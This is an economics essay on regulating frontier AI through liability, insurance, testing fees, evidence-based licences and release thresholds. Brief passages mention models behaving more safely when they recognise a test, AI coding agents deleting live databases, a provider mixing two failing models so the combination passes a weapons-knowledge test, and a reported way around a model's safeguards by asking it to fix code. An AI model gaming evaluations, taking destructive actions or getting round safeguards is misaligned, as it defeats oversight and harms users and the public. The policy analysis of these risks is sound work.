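Insurance encourages care if the insurer can observe it. An insurer that could verify the safeguard would charge the AI developer $0.4 billion for full cover with the safeguard and $2 billion without it. If the insurer can't verify it, a fully covered developer has no financial reason to install it. The insurer then has to charge $2 billion, and the developer stays out. Shavell found that when insurers can't observe care, compulsory insurance may be worse than requiring people to own a minimum amount of assets.

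The insurer must also be able to pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so the whole industry couldn't honour a $2 trillion policy. The largest total cover that any one company buys is probably no more than $20 billion. Adding $20 billion of cover to the developer's own $200 billion raises the developer's expected cost from $0.2 billion to $0.22 billion. Trout suggests that the government could insure against larger disasters and charge premiums based on risk, which would amount to a Pigouvian tax.

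### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes another way to charge developers for the risk of harm too large for them to pay for. When a model causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the risk the developer imposed on others, so the developer would pay for the catastrophic risk while it was still solvent.

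Suppose the example's model also has a 1% chance of causing a near miss that does $1 billion of harm. The expected harm that the developer couldn't pay for after a catastrophe is $1.8 billion. To make up for it, a court must award punitive damages after a near miss of $1.8 billion divided by 1%, or $180 billion, which the developer can just afford. If near misses were half as likely, the award would have to be $360 billion, and the developer couldn't pay that either. The method therefore works best when near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

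Punitive damages of this kind require a court to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and how often near misses occur. An award of 180 times the actual harm would also face legal obstacles, because the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A developer facing such an award would also have a strong reason to hide its near misses.

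Even if courts got the numbers right, the developer would be spending money to avoid near misses, which may not have the same causes as catastrophes. The economists Yongmin Chen and Xinyu Hua examine a similar difficulty in *The Economic Journal* (2026). They model AI products that can cause ordinary losses to third parties and also carry an extreme risk, too large for full liability to be practical. An earlier version of the paper, *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024), gives self-driving vehicles as an example.

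Chen and Hua find that making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can raise welfare, even if they do less research as a result, because it discourages them from giving the AI too much autonomy. A well-designed liability rule can reach the best outcome when research is "balanced" and reduces the AI's risk in general. But no liability rule can do so when research is aimed specifically at the extreme risk, because a developer that pays extra for ordinary accidents gains nothing from research that would prevent only catastrophes. In that case, regulations that limit the extreme risk can do better.

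This is an argument for limits on extreme risk alongside liability for ordinary harm, though "can do better" is weaker than "always does better".

### Using liability and regulation together

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better. Liability has an advantage when companies know more about their risks than the government does, and it tends to cost less to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation has an advantage when companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might do, or when victims might never sue. Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

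Frontier AI developers know more than regulators about their risks, which favors liability, but some of the possible harms exceed the developers' assets, which favors regulation. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator who knows little about individual companies can set a basic standard, and liability can encourage companies that can do more to exceed it.

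In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung apply this reasoning to AI. They think damages are a useful supplement to regulation but a poor substitute, because damages can't give a company a reason to prevent harm beyond the company's own worth. They add that judges sometimes reduce liability for very large harms because full liability would be unfair, so a developer may expect to pay even less than p × min(A, H).

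### Making rivals share the bill

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Friedman calls this shared residual liability and models it on the funds that US states use to protect customers of failed insurers.

Suppose the developer in the example has four rivals, each also with $200 billion. Victims could then collect up to $1 trillion from the five companies. The developer still expects to pay only $0.2 billion, so it has no new financial reason to be careful. But its rivals now expect to pay $0.8 billion between them. The safeguard would save them $0.64 billion, so they would gain from pressing the developer to install it, or even from paying its full $0.3 billion cost themselves.

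Other developers are probably better than a government office at judging whether a safeguard works. But they would need enough access to a competitor's model to judge, and some way to make the competitor act on their judgment. Friedman suggests that they might form a mutual insurance company, as many large US law firms have done, or agree to share safety research.

Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. Both are easy to measure but may have little to do with danger. A careful company with a large computing budget could have to pay a big share of the bill for harm caused by a reckless one. If the rivals in the example share equally, each has an expected bill of $0.2 billion. A rival whose profit is less than that would do better to leave the industry, even if its model is perfectly safe.

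In *From Pigou to Extended Liability* (2010), the economist Jean Tirole considers more broadly how to charge firms for the harm they do when they can't easily raise money. One answer is to make a guarantor or business partner liable for what the firm can't pay. That gives the guarantor a reason to watch the firm. But the guarantor will want to be paid, and a safe firm with little access to finance may not be able to afford the fee.

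### Excluding developers by wealth

A regulator could also bar any developer that owns less than a set amount from releasing a model. The remaining developers have more to lose, so they take more care and are less likely to release a model that does more harm than good. The regulator needs to know only what each developer owns.

The rule's disadvantage is that it excludes developers for being poor, which is different from having a dangerous model or facing a high cost to meet a standard. Suppose a small developer has $1 billion, expects a profit of $100 million, and has a model with only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the $2 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $20 million, so releasing the model is worth $80 million after subtracting that harm. A minimum of $375 billion, the amount that would persuade the first developer to install its safeguard, keeps this small developer out. A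 company with $400 billion and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe meets the minimum. If no safeguard exists for its model, the company still releases the model for a profit of $1 billion, because it expects to pay only $0.4 billion.

In Shavell's 2005 model, requiring people to own a minimum amount of assets before they engage in an activity is worthwhile if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care. The best minimum is always less than the full harm. People who own almost enough to pay for the harm have almost the right incentives, so admitting them does very little damage, and some of their activities are well worth allowing.

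Shavell assumes that everyone could do the same amount of harm and that wealth is unrelated to what people gain from the activity. Neither assumption fits frontier AI very well. The richest developers can afford to train the most capable models, which may be able to do the most harm. A minimum-asset rule could therefore exclude all but the companies with the most dangerous models, although these companies would also have the most to lose.

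In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh (2019) changed Shavell's model so that people control the size of the harm instead of its probability. They found that banning everyone who couldn't pay for the full harm can then be the best policy. This fits the earlier example, where the developer had no financial reason to reduce the harm from $2 trillion to $300 billion. For AI, the case for a ban would matter most where safety work limits the harm an accident causes. Taken literally, though, such a ban would exclude every developer from any activity that might cause a catastrophe too large for them to pay for.

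The case for a minimum also depends on who the victims are. Shavell (2002), in *Minimum Asset Requirements And Compulsory Liability Insurances*, found that such rules are desirable only when the victims aren't the firm's own customers. Customers who understand a risk will pay less for a dangerous product, so the firm already has a reason to make it safer. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. By contrast, *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services, often from young companies with little money, whose own users suffer if the advice is bad. These companies may be unable to pay even ordinary claims, and market pressure may not protect their users much either, because users often can't judge legal advice.

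### Whether large AI developers can pay

Trout's study tests whether frontier developers are judgment-proof and finds little sign that the largest are. The result surprised Trout, who had earlier argued that inability to pay was the industry's main problem. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but other organisations funded the study.

The test is whether a developer could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each has assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups, such as Mistral and Cohere, plausibly couldn't. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. That assessment used figures from the first half of 2025, and both companies have grown a great deal since.

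Trout argues that other problems distort developers' decisions more. Companies are racing for market share, and each has too little reason to pay for safety research that its rivals can copy. An accident at one company could damage the reputation of the whole industry, and founders tend to be overconfident. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. This is a guess about two people, but a fair objection to a formula that assumes developers care only about expected payments.

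The finding doesn't apply to much larger harms. Friedman argues that no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and uses COVID-19's estimated $16 trillion cost to the United States as a comparison. The table shows what share of different harms two developers could pay, with and without an extra $20 billion of insurance.

| Harm | Developer with $5 billion | With insurance | Developer with $200 billion | With insurance |
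|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $200 billion | 2.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| $2 trillion | 0.25% | 1.25% | 10% | 11% |
| $16 trillion | 0.03% | 0.16% | 1.25% | 1.4% |

Trout and Friedman are therefore both right about the cases they consider. Insurance helps most when a small developer causes a moderate disaster and makes almost no difference when a large developer causes an enormous one.

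The largest companies may have more at stake than their assets, because their owners would also lose future profits in a bankruptcy. A company with a market value of $3 trillion has more to lose than the $2 trillion in the example. But its shares might fall sharply in a catastrophe, and even the full $3 trillion would cover less than a fifth of a $16 trillion loss.

There is some evidence that companies respond to limits on what they can lose. Trout cites studies of environmental harm, including one of oil and gas drilling, that found strong signs of the judgment-proof problem and improvements after insurance became mandatory. Those harms were far smaller than the ones that worry AI researchers.

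### The case for a narrow insurance mandate

Trout still favours compulsory insurance for frontier developers, mainly because an insurer with money at stake would monitor them and pay for safety research. These benefits depend heavily on how the law is written. If it required many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, insurers would probably exclude catastrophes where they could and wait for claims data before doing much about safety. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries known as captives, which would put little pressure on them.

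Trout would instead require only a few frontier developers to insure against named catastrophic risks, which the insurer couldn't exclude. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high rating for financial strength, and a developer's own captive insurer wouldn't count. Trout expects a single specialised insurer to provide this cover, because few insurers would want the business. It could be a mutual owned by the developers, or an association that the government forces insurance companies to form. The US nuclear industry has both a mutual and a specialised insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers and inspects power plants.

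A single insurer would keep more of the benefit from any safety research it paid for, since no competitor could copy the results and undercut it. But it would have little at stake. If a developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an insurer with a $2 billion limit has an expected payout of only $2 million. Covering smaller, more likely disasters as well would give the insurer more reason to act, but it would still have little financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $2 billion or $2 trillion. Trout thinks safety efforts probably stop responding to the size of the liability beyond some point, so a high limit may be enough. The proposal depends heavily on this, and there's no direct evidence for it in AI.

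Insurers would also struggle to judge how dangerous each developer is, but they could base premiums on something easy to check, such as the scale of a company's operations. Trout argues that this would at least discourage developers from deploying too widely. But it would have the same weakness as other uniform charges.

### What insurers cover and what they exclude

Few business insurance policies mention AI. Trout reports that brokers expected existing policies to cover most losses AI had caused by 2025, such as those from false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. But insurers began adding exclusions that year. In November 2025, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, was preparing to introduce generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

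Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reports that other major insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors, where the victim is easy to identify and the loss is easy to measure. Tran notes that for disasters on the scale of a nuclear accident, a government often has to pay the losses above private insurers' limits.

AI agents that act on their own are harder to insure. In 2025 and 2026, AI coding agents deleted companies' live databases and wiped users' files. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), most cyber and software policies are designed for data breaches, outages and professional errors rather than this kind of damage. Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can't sensibly price a general-purpose agent, because the same model may be harmless in a test but cause ruinous losses in a bank. Insurers could price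 an agent with a defined job, restricted permissions and a record of its actions. In a simulation, charging every customer the same amount made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial users received a subsidy of up to $55,000.

Losses are also harder to insure when one failure can hit many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can predict its average loss of $100,000 per customer to within about $10,000 (one standard deviation). If one faulty update would hit everyone at once, the standard deviation is about $1 million per customer, and adding more customers doesn't reduce it. Logue (2026) similarly argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that the market risk behind AI financial advice is uninsurable because it affects so many clients together.

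Catastrophic harm is mostly uninsured. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any one claim. Insurers told Trout that they might cover catastrophic AI risk up to a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of about 6% to 10% of the coverage limit. Trout expects them not to offer coverage much above $500 million.

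Insurers have managed some new risks well once they recognised them. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet US cyber insurers' claims came to only 32% of their premiums that year. But insurers didn't foresee the September 11 attacks or the long COVID-19 lockdowns, and an AI catastrophe might be just as unexpected.

### When an insurer's refusal keeps a developer out

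A developer that can't get insurance can still release its model unless the law requires insurance. If the law does, an insurer's refusal blocks the release just as a regulator's would. Insurers may turn away safe applicants along with risky ones, as in the markets that Hendren studied.

An insurer's reasons for refusing a model also differ from a regulator's. A regulator should compare the model's benefits with its expected harm, while an insurer compares the premium with the claims it expects and the capital it must set aside. The insurer receives none of the wider benefits of a release, so it may refuse to cover a valuable model just because it can't estimate the risk. It may also cover a model that could cause a $2 trillion catastrophe, since its own loss stops at the policy limit.

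A high premium can exclude a developer, just as a refusal can. At 6% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million. The developer with a $1 billion profit would pay this and release its model. The small developer would have to stay out because its profit is only $100 million, even though its model is 100 times less likely to cause the catastrophe. Trout suggests that smaller developers could buy less cover, in proportion to their activity. This would let more of them in but leave less money for victims.

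Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that liability rules that make insurance much more expensive can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Trout likewise says that stopping AI development because nobody will insure it would be a hollow victory for safety. Governments could avoid that by forcing insurers to offer cover through a joint association, but the association could still set a premium that some developers couldn't afford. In a mutual of developers, existing members would have a say in whether a new competitor could get the insurance it needed to enter the market.

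## Tests and fees that make unsafe developers stay out

A regulator can keep dangerous developers out without learning which ones they are, if it charges a fee for a test that dangerous models usually fail. A flat charge can't do this, because how much a developer is willing to pay doesn't indicate how much harm it would do to others. A test result depends on the model, so the same fee can be worth paying for a safe developer but not for an unsafe one.

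Suppose a developer must pay a fee C to have its model tested, and may release the model only if it passes. A release would earn R, which includes everything the developer gains, such as a higher valuation as well as sales. An unsafe model passes with probability a and a safe one with probability b. A developer that knows its model is unsafe expects to earn aR, so it stays out if

aR ≤ C.

A developer that knows its model is safe enters if

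bR > C.

If safe models are more likely to pass than unsafe ones, some fee satisfies both conditions. At that fee, the unsafe developer stays out without the regulator having to identify it.

Suppose R is $10 billion. If 5% of unsafe models pass, the fee must be at least $500 million. If the regulator can charge only $50 million, the share of unsafe models that pass must be 0.5% or lower. A safe developer with an 80% chance of passing expects to earn $8 billion and would pay either fee.

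This also works for developers A, B and C in the earlier example, who gain 10, 6 and 12 from deploying and cause expected harm of 2, 3 and 20. If A and B pass 80% of the time and C passes 5% of the time, any fee between 0.6 and 4.8 keeps C out and lets the others in. If the test itself costs nothing, welfare is 8.8, compared with 3 under the best uniform charge. A fully informed regulator could achieve 11, because A and B would not lose releases to failed tests. The regulator needs to know the pass rates and roughly what a release is worth to each developer, and must be able to stop a release after a failed test.

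### Lessons from drug trials

The idea comes from work on drug approval, where the cost of a clinical trial acts as the fee. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) showed that a regulator can screen out companies with bad drugs by committing to a simple statistical test. The right false-approval rate is the cost of the trial divided by the company's benefit from approval, or C/R in the notation above.

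Regulators and scientists usually set this rate by convention, often at 5% or 1%. In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), Tetenov calculated it from average figures for the last stage of drug trials. Dividing a trial cost of $119.2 million by a profit of $802 million gives 14.9%. The test must be stricter when a company has more to gain, so the rate falls to 2.7% for the top tenth of drugs, whose sales are 5.5 times the average.

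Tetenov sees the test as a deterrent rather than a measurement, so if it works, companies with bad drugs never run the trial. Tetenov's earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), argues that a regulator should deter every bad proposal if the supply of them is almost unlimited. A regulator that thinks a fair share of proposals are good should use a looser test, which lets in some slightly bad ones but approves good ones more often. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, also study a regulator that weighs approving bad proposals against rejecting good ones and accounts for how its test affects who applies. But a regulator that already deters bad proposals can't easily tell how many there would be without the deterrent.

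Tetenov's draft also points out that if good products always earned more than bad ones, the regulator could replace the test with a fee set between the two amounts. That wouldn't work in the example, where C has the most to gain.

A developer could also submit many versions of a model. If a single attempt loses money on average, so does every further attempt, as long as the developer pays each time. A safe developer that fails through bad luck may find it worthwhile to pay again. But suppose one $500 million fee covers ten versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing. An unsafe developer then has a 40% chance of getting at least one version through, which is worth $4 billion on average. To keep that developer out, the regulator would have to cut the false-pass rate to about 0.5% per version. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find more generally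 that tests should be stricter when a fixed cost covers many attempts, but need no correction when the cost rises in proportion to the number of attempts.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how large profits can undermine a test. A company pays $10 million for a trial that leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million, so it runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, about 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective.

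Bates and colleagues also calculated what a company could expect to gain by submitting a placebo under three simplified versions of the US approval process, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total.

| Evidence required | Chance of approving a placebo | Expected gain if approval is worth $1 billion | Expected gain if it is worth $10 billion | Expected gain if it is worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
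| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with stronger evidence | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The break-even case in the middle of the table is equivalent to the $50 million fee in the AI example. The table shows how quickly a deterrent can fail as approval becomes more valuable. It doesn't show that companies actually profit from placebos, because the US regulator has considerable discretion and doesn't follow any of these rules mechanically. An AI evaluation might cost far less than a drug trial, while a release might be worth tens of billions of dollars. The cost of testing would then deter hardly anyone, and the regulator would need a separate fee or a very low false-pass rate.

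### Licences that grow with the evidence

A regulator can grant partial approval. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, suggest letting a company sell more of a drug, or profit more from it, when the evidence that it works is stronger. Bates and colleagues turn this into a licence that caps the company's profit based on the trial result. A company with a bad product stays out if its cap would average no more than the fee.

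Regulators can design such licences using e-values. An e-value is a statistical score that can't be negative and averages at most 1 when the product being tested is bad. If the cap equals the fee multiplied by an e-value, no company with a bad product can expect a profit. Bates and colleagues prove that these licences give the regulator the best guaranteed result when it has no idea how many products are bad.

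The regulator then doesn't need to know R, if it can enforce the cap. For a $50 million fee, it could offer a licence to earn up to $1 billion for passing a test with a 5% false-pass rate, up to $10 billion for a test with a 0.5% rate, or up to $100 billion for a test with a 0.05% rate. An unsafe developer at best breaks even on each, while a safe one can choose the licence that suits its business. The cap might be hard to enforce on a company that uses the same model in dozens of products.

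*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the method to evidence that builds up over time. It uses a running score that, if the product is unsafe, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 and at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. With a fee of $50 million, the regulator could let a developer earn $500 million once its score reaches 20, and another $5 billion once it reaches 200. A developer with an unsafe product expects at most $25 million from each stage, so it can't expect to profit, no matter when it stops testing.

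Such a schedule would fit the staged releases described in the earlier section on disagreement, because a developer could start earning before testing ended. But Chugg and colleagues assume that a developer pays only at the start, not for each later round. They also assume that the regulator can't take back earlier earnings if later results are worse.

### Why a mixture of failing models must fail

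Singh and colleagues apply this approach to AI in the model of entry fees and licences described earlier. A provider picks its own licence, so it is in effect betting on its own AI model. No licence may be profitable on average for a provider that breaks the regulator's rule, and at least one must be profitable on average for a provider that complies.

A model's evidence distribution describes how often it produces each possible test result. Singh and colleagues prove that licences can meet both conditions exactly when the distributions that break the rule form a closed, convex set. Convex means that any mixture of distributions that break the rule also breaks it. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly on the limit breaks the rule.

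Suppose a regulator asks a model questions about chemical and biological weapons, and fails it if more than 15% of its answers in either area are dangerous. One model gives dangerous answers to 20% of the chemistry questions and none of the biology questions, and another does the reverse. Both fail. But a provider could send each question to one of the two at random. The combined system would give dangerous answers 10% of the time in each area and would pass, even though neither model had become safer.

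Now suppose a licence pays according to the answer to one randomly chosen question. The combined system's expected revenue is the average of the two models' expected revenues, so if it can earn back the fee, at least one of the failing models can too. The regulator therefore has to let in a model that breaks the rule or keep out a system that complies with it. A limit of 8% on dangerous answers across both areas avoids this problem, because both models and every mixture of them average 10% and so exceed the limit.

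The regulator shouldn't want to license the combined system while rejecting each model on its own, even though a long enough test would let it tell them apart. An attacker who keeps repeating a question will soon reach whichever model answers it, so the combined system reveals everything that either model would.

Singh and colleagues list worst-case performance across subgroups among the measures that suit their method. But a rule that sets a minimum score for every subgroup appears to fail their condition, for the same reason as the weapons rule. Two models that each score too low on a different subgroup can pass when a provider mixes them.

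### Experiments with birds and simulated data

Singh and colleagues ran three experiments, each 30 times. In the first, a test had three possible results, and the regulator banned three probability distributions over them. Each distribution gave a different result a 30% chance and the other two 35% each. A simulated provider mixed the three distributions evenly, so that each result came up a third of the time. A regulator that compared the evidence with each banned distribution separately gave the provider a licence, but one that also banned mixtures of them did not.

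The second experiment used Waterbirds, a standard image set for studying models that rely on misleading clues. Models must tell waterbirds from landbirds, but 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear against water, so a model can do well by looking at the background instead of the bird. One provider trained its model in the usual way, which often leads a model to rely on the background. Another used a training method that reduces this reliance.

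The fee was 15 and the maximum revenue was 250. After 300 calibration images, the second provider's licence grew to the maximum, while the first provider's never became large enough to recover the fee. Almost all of the difference came from hard images, such as waterbirds on land.

The third experiment simulated yes-or-no predictions about two groups. Providers had to keep the difference between the groups' rates of "yes" below 0.6. A provider with a difference of 0.4 entered, and one with a difference of 0.6 stayed out. But the licence depended on how often a pair of predictions, one from each group, disagreed, which can overstate the difference between the rates. If the predictions are independent and the lower rate is 10%, as in the simulation, providers with differences between about 0.53 and 0.6 comply with the rule but expect to lose money. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this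 may keep some compliant providers out, but they expect it to affect only those very close to the limit.

These tasks are very different from assessing catastrophic risk. An image of a bird has a correct label that the regulator can check immediately, and mistakes are common and harmless. In the Waterbirds experiment, the regulator also defined the banned behaviour using the kind of model it was trying to exclude. A regulator worried about an AI-assisted pandemic has no such example and can't wait to observe the outcome, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as answers to questions about virology. The theorem applies only to what the test measures, so it can't establish that a developer with good results is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

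### A choice between audits and liability

In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (2026), the economist Roland Fryer argues that the basic difficulty in regulating AI is that officials often can't observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour. One response is to let developers choose between two sets of rules. A developer could give a certified auditor full access in return for lighter requirements, or keep its work private and accept strict liability.

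The choice sorts developers if an audit is cheap for safe ones and ruinous for dangerous ones. Let k be the cost of opening up to an auditor, d the chance that the auditor finds a serious problem, F the penalty if that happens, and H the developer's expected damages under strict liability. The developer prefers the audit if

k + dF < H.

Suppose k is 0.5 and F is 25, in the units of the earlier example, and the auditor finds a serious problem in 5% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. The table adds developer D, which is as dangerous as C but has much more to gain.

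| Developer | Gain from deploying | Expected cost with an audit | Expected cost with liability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.75 | 2 | Audit |
| B | 6 | 1.75 | 3 | Audit |
| C | 12 | 20.5 | 20 | Stays out |
| D | 30 | 20.5 | 20 | Liability |

The penalty has to be in a fairly narrow range. If F were 20, D would choose the audit, since its expected cost would be only 16.5. If F were above 30, A would choose liability to avoid the risk of a false alarm. Keeping C out is easier, because any penalty above about 14.4 makes the audit's expected cost higher than C's gain of 12.

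But strict liability alone would lead to the same releases without anyone having to pay for audits. So the audit option is worth adding only if it does something else, such as finding a danger before it causes harm or sparing safe developers from unpredictable lawsuits. Fryer gives some evidence that such lawsuits matter. Companies Fryer works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that chose better than people did, because the legal risk wasn't worth it.

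The menu works badly if developers can't pay the damages. In the earlier example, C's limited assets reduce its expected payment from 20 to 5. C would then choose liability over an audit it badly needs, release its model and expect a profit of 7. The regulator could require proof of insurance from anyone who chooses liability, or charge more than 7 for that option. Neither would affect A and B, which choose the audit anyway.

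### Developers that don't know whether their models are safe

The calculations so far assume that each developer knows whether its model is safe. Suppose instead that a developer thinks there is a probability s that it is. Its chance of passing is

a + (b − a)s.

With the earlier pass rates of 5% for unsafe models and 80% for safe ones, a developer that thinks its model has only a 10% chance of being safe has a 12.5% chance of passing. If a release would earn $10 billion, the developer expects to earn $1.25 billion, so it pays the minimum fee of $500 million. That fee keeps out only the unsafe developers that are certain their models are unsafe.

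Suppose a safe release is worth $10 billion to society and an unsafe one does $100 billion more harm than good. If the developer's estimate is right, letting it take the test loses society $3.7 billion on average. A fee of $1.25 billion would keep it out. A fee of $4.25 billion would keep out every developer that thinks its model is more likely to be unsafe than safe, but a developer sure that its model is safe would still enter. The regulator therefore has a good reason to charge well above the minimum when developers are uncertain whether their models are safe.

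Tetenov's 2014 draft shows that if test results follow a normal distribution and a company's profit doesn't rise faster and faster with quality, the original false-approval rate still deters every company whose product the regulator would expect to be harmful, despite this kind of uncertainty. In Tetenov's counterexample, approval brings a company nothing for a bad product, 1 for a neutral one and 10 for a very good one, and the trial costs 0.5. A company with a 90% chance of a bad product and a 10% chance of a very good one runs the trial, even though the regulator expects to lose from it. AI developers may face similar payoffs if the company with the best model captures most of the market.

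A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will enter at any fee below $8 billion. Only the test can stop it, and 5% of such models pass it. If models behave more safely when they recognise a test, more unsafe ones will pass than the regulator expects, and the fee it sets will be too low.

### Safe developers that can't afford the fee

A fee large enough to deter the biggest developers can also shut out small ones. With a fee of $500 million and an 80% chance of passing, a developer needs to earn more than $625 million from a release to make the test worthwhile. A start-up with a safe model that would earn $400 million stays out. Some larger safe developers may also stay out to avoid a 20% risk of losing $500 million. Bates and colleagues note that their licences, which deter cautious companies with bad products, may also deter some cautious companies with good ones.

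Refunding the fee to developers that pass would help a lot. An unsafe developer would rarely get its money back, so the minimum fee needed to deter it would rise only from $500 million to about $526 million. A safe developer would lose the fee only if it failed, so its release would need to earn only about $132 million to be worthwhile. But the start-up would still have to raise $526 million before the test, and investors may not lend it the money if they can't judge whether its model is safe.

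The regulator could instead charge $50 million for a licence that caps profit at $1 billion. The start-up would expect to earn $320 million and could more easily raise the fee. A larger developer with an unsafe model would gain nothing from this licence, since a 5% chance of $1 billion is worth only $50 million, the same as the fee. However, the cap doesn't limit the harm a model can do. If an unsafe developer misjudged its model and passed by luck, the cap would offer little protection, especially if the developer had released the model's weights for anyone to download.

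## Setting the threshold when risk is measured with error

A regulator that tests models before release has to choose a pass mark. The right mark depends on how much a release is worth, how much harm it could do, and how likely the test is to be wrong.

### Where the line belongs

Suppose releasing a model is worth v. The release causes harm of hL if the model is safe and hH if it is dangerous, and the regulator thinks the probability of danger is p. The expected harm is then (1 − p)hL + p × hH. The regulator should permit the release if v is at least that large, which gives the threshold

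p ≤ (v − hL)/(hH − hL).

If v = 4, hL = 1 and hH = 21, the threshold is 15%. If the release is worth 11 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 50%.

A single threshold for all developers is therefore wrong when the values of their releases differ. Suppose one developer's release is worth 4, another's is worth 11, and each model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, which makes the expected harm of each 7. A threshold of 15% bars both and loses a net gain of 4 from the second release, while a threshold of 50% permits both and causes a net loss of 3 from the first. A charge of 7 keeps out the first developer and lets in the second. The main advantage of a charge is that it does this without the regulator needing to know what either release is worth.

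An accurate charge can do much better than a common threshold. If half of releases are worth 4, half are worth 11 and every probability of danger is equally likely, the best common threshold is 32.5%. It produces about 22% less welfare than an accurate charge would.

However, the charge works this well only if developers receive the full value of their releases. If the second developer collects 6 of the 11 and its users get the rest, a charge of 7 keeps it out. A regulator setting a threshold could count the users' share if it had a good estimate.

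### The cost of each mistake

With v = 4, wrongly barring a safe model causes a loss of 3, and wrongly permitting a dangerous one causes a loss of 17. The 15% threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two.

In practice, the regulator sees a test score instead of the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous. Safe models score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The regulator bars any model that scores above a chosen threshold.

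| Highest score that passes | Safe models wrongly barred | Dangerous models wrongly permitted | Average loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | 12% | 21% | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | 2% | 50% | 0.91 |

The best threshold is a score of about 1.2, at which a model has roughly a 15% chance of being dangerous. The regulator still permits a fifth of the dangerous models at that threshold. If the average scores of dangerous and safe models were only 1 apart, the smallest possible loss would nearly double, to 1.28.

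A wide range around a risk estimate doesn't by itself justify a stricter threshold. Suppose the regulator thinks a model's chance of being dangerous is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is 10%, so releasing the model has the same expected value, 1, as releasing one with a known 10% risk. But if another month of testing would show which figure is right, the regulator could release the model only if the risk is 1%, which raises the expected value to 1.4. The uncertainty is then a reason to wait, as long as the loss from the delay is less than 0.4.

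### Mistakes that last

The loss from each mistake also depends on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose a model would be useful for five years, and everyone learns after one year whether it is safe, whether the regulator permitted or barred it. Barring a safe model causes a loss of 3 a year, and permitting a dangerous one causes a loss of 17 a year.

| What the regulator can correct after a year | Cost of barring a safe model | Cost of permitting a dangerous model | Threshold |
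|---|---|---|---|
| Either mistake | 3 | 17 | 15% |
| Only a wrong refusal | 3 | 85 | 3.4% |
| Only a wrong release | 15 | 17 | 47% |
| Neither mistake | 15 | 85 | 15% |

The second row applies to downloadable model weights, which nobody can recall after release. The third row might apply to a start-up that goes bankrupt while waiting for permission. Irreversible harm justifies a stricter threshold only if refusals are easier to reverse than releases.

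The US order of June 2026 that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline may have been a wrong refusal. The government was reacting to a reported way around the model's safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* (2026) that the method amounted to asking Fable to fix some code, and that older models could also easily find the weaknesses it found. If that account is right, the order did little for safety. But the government lifted it in under three weeks, so it did much less harm than a permanent ban would have.

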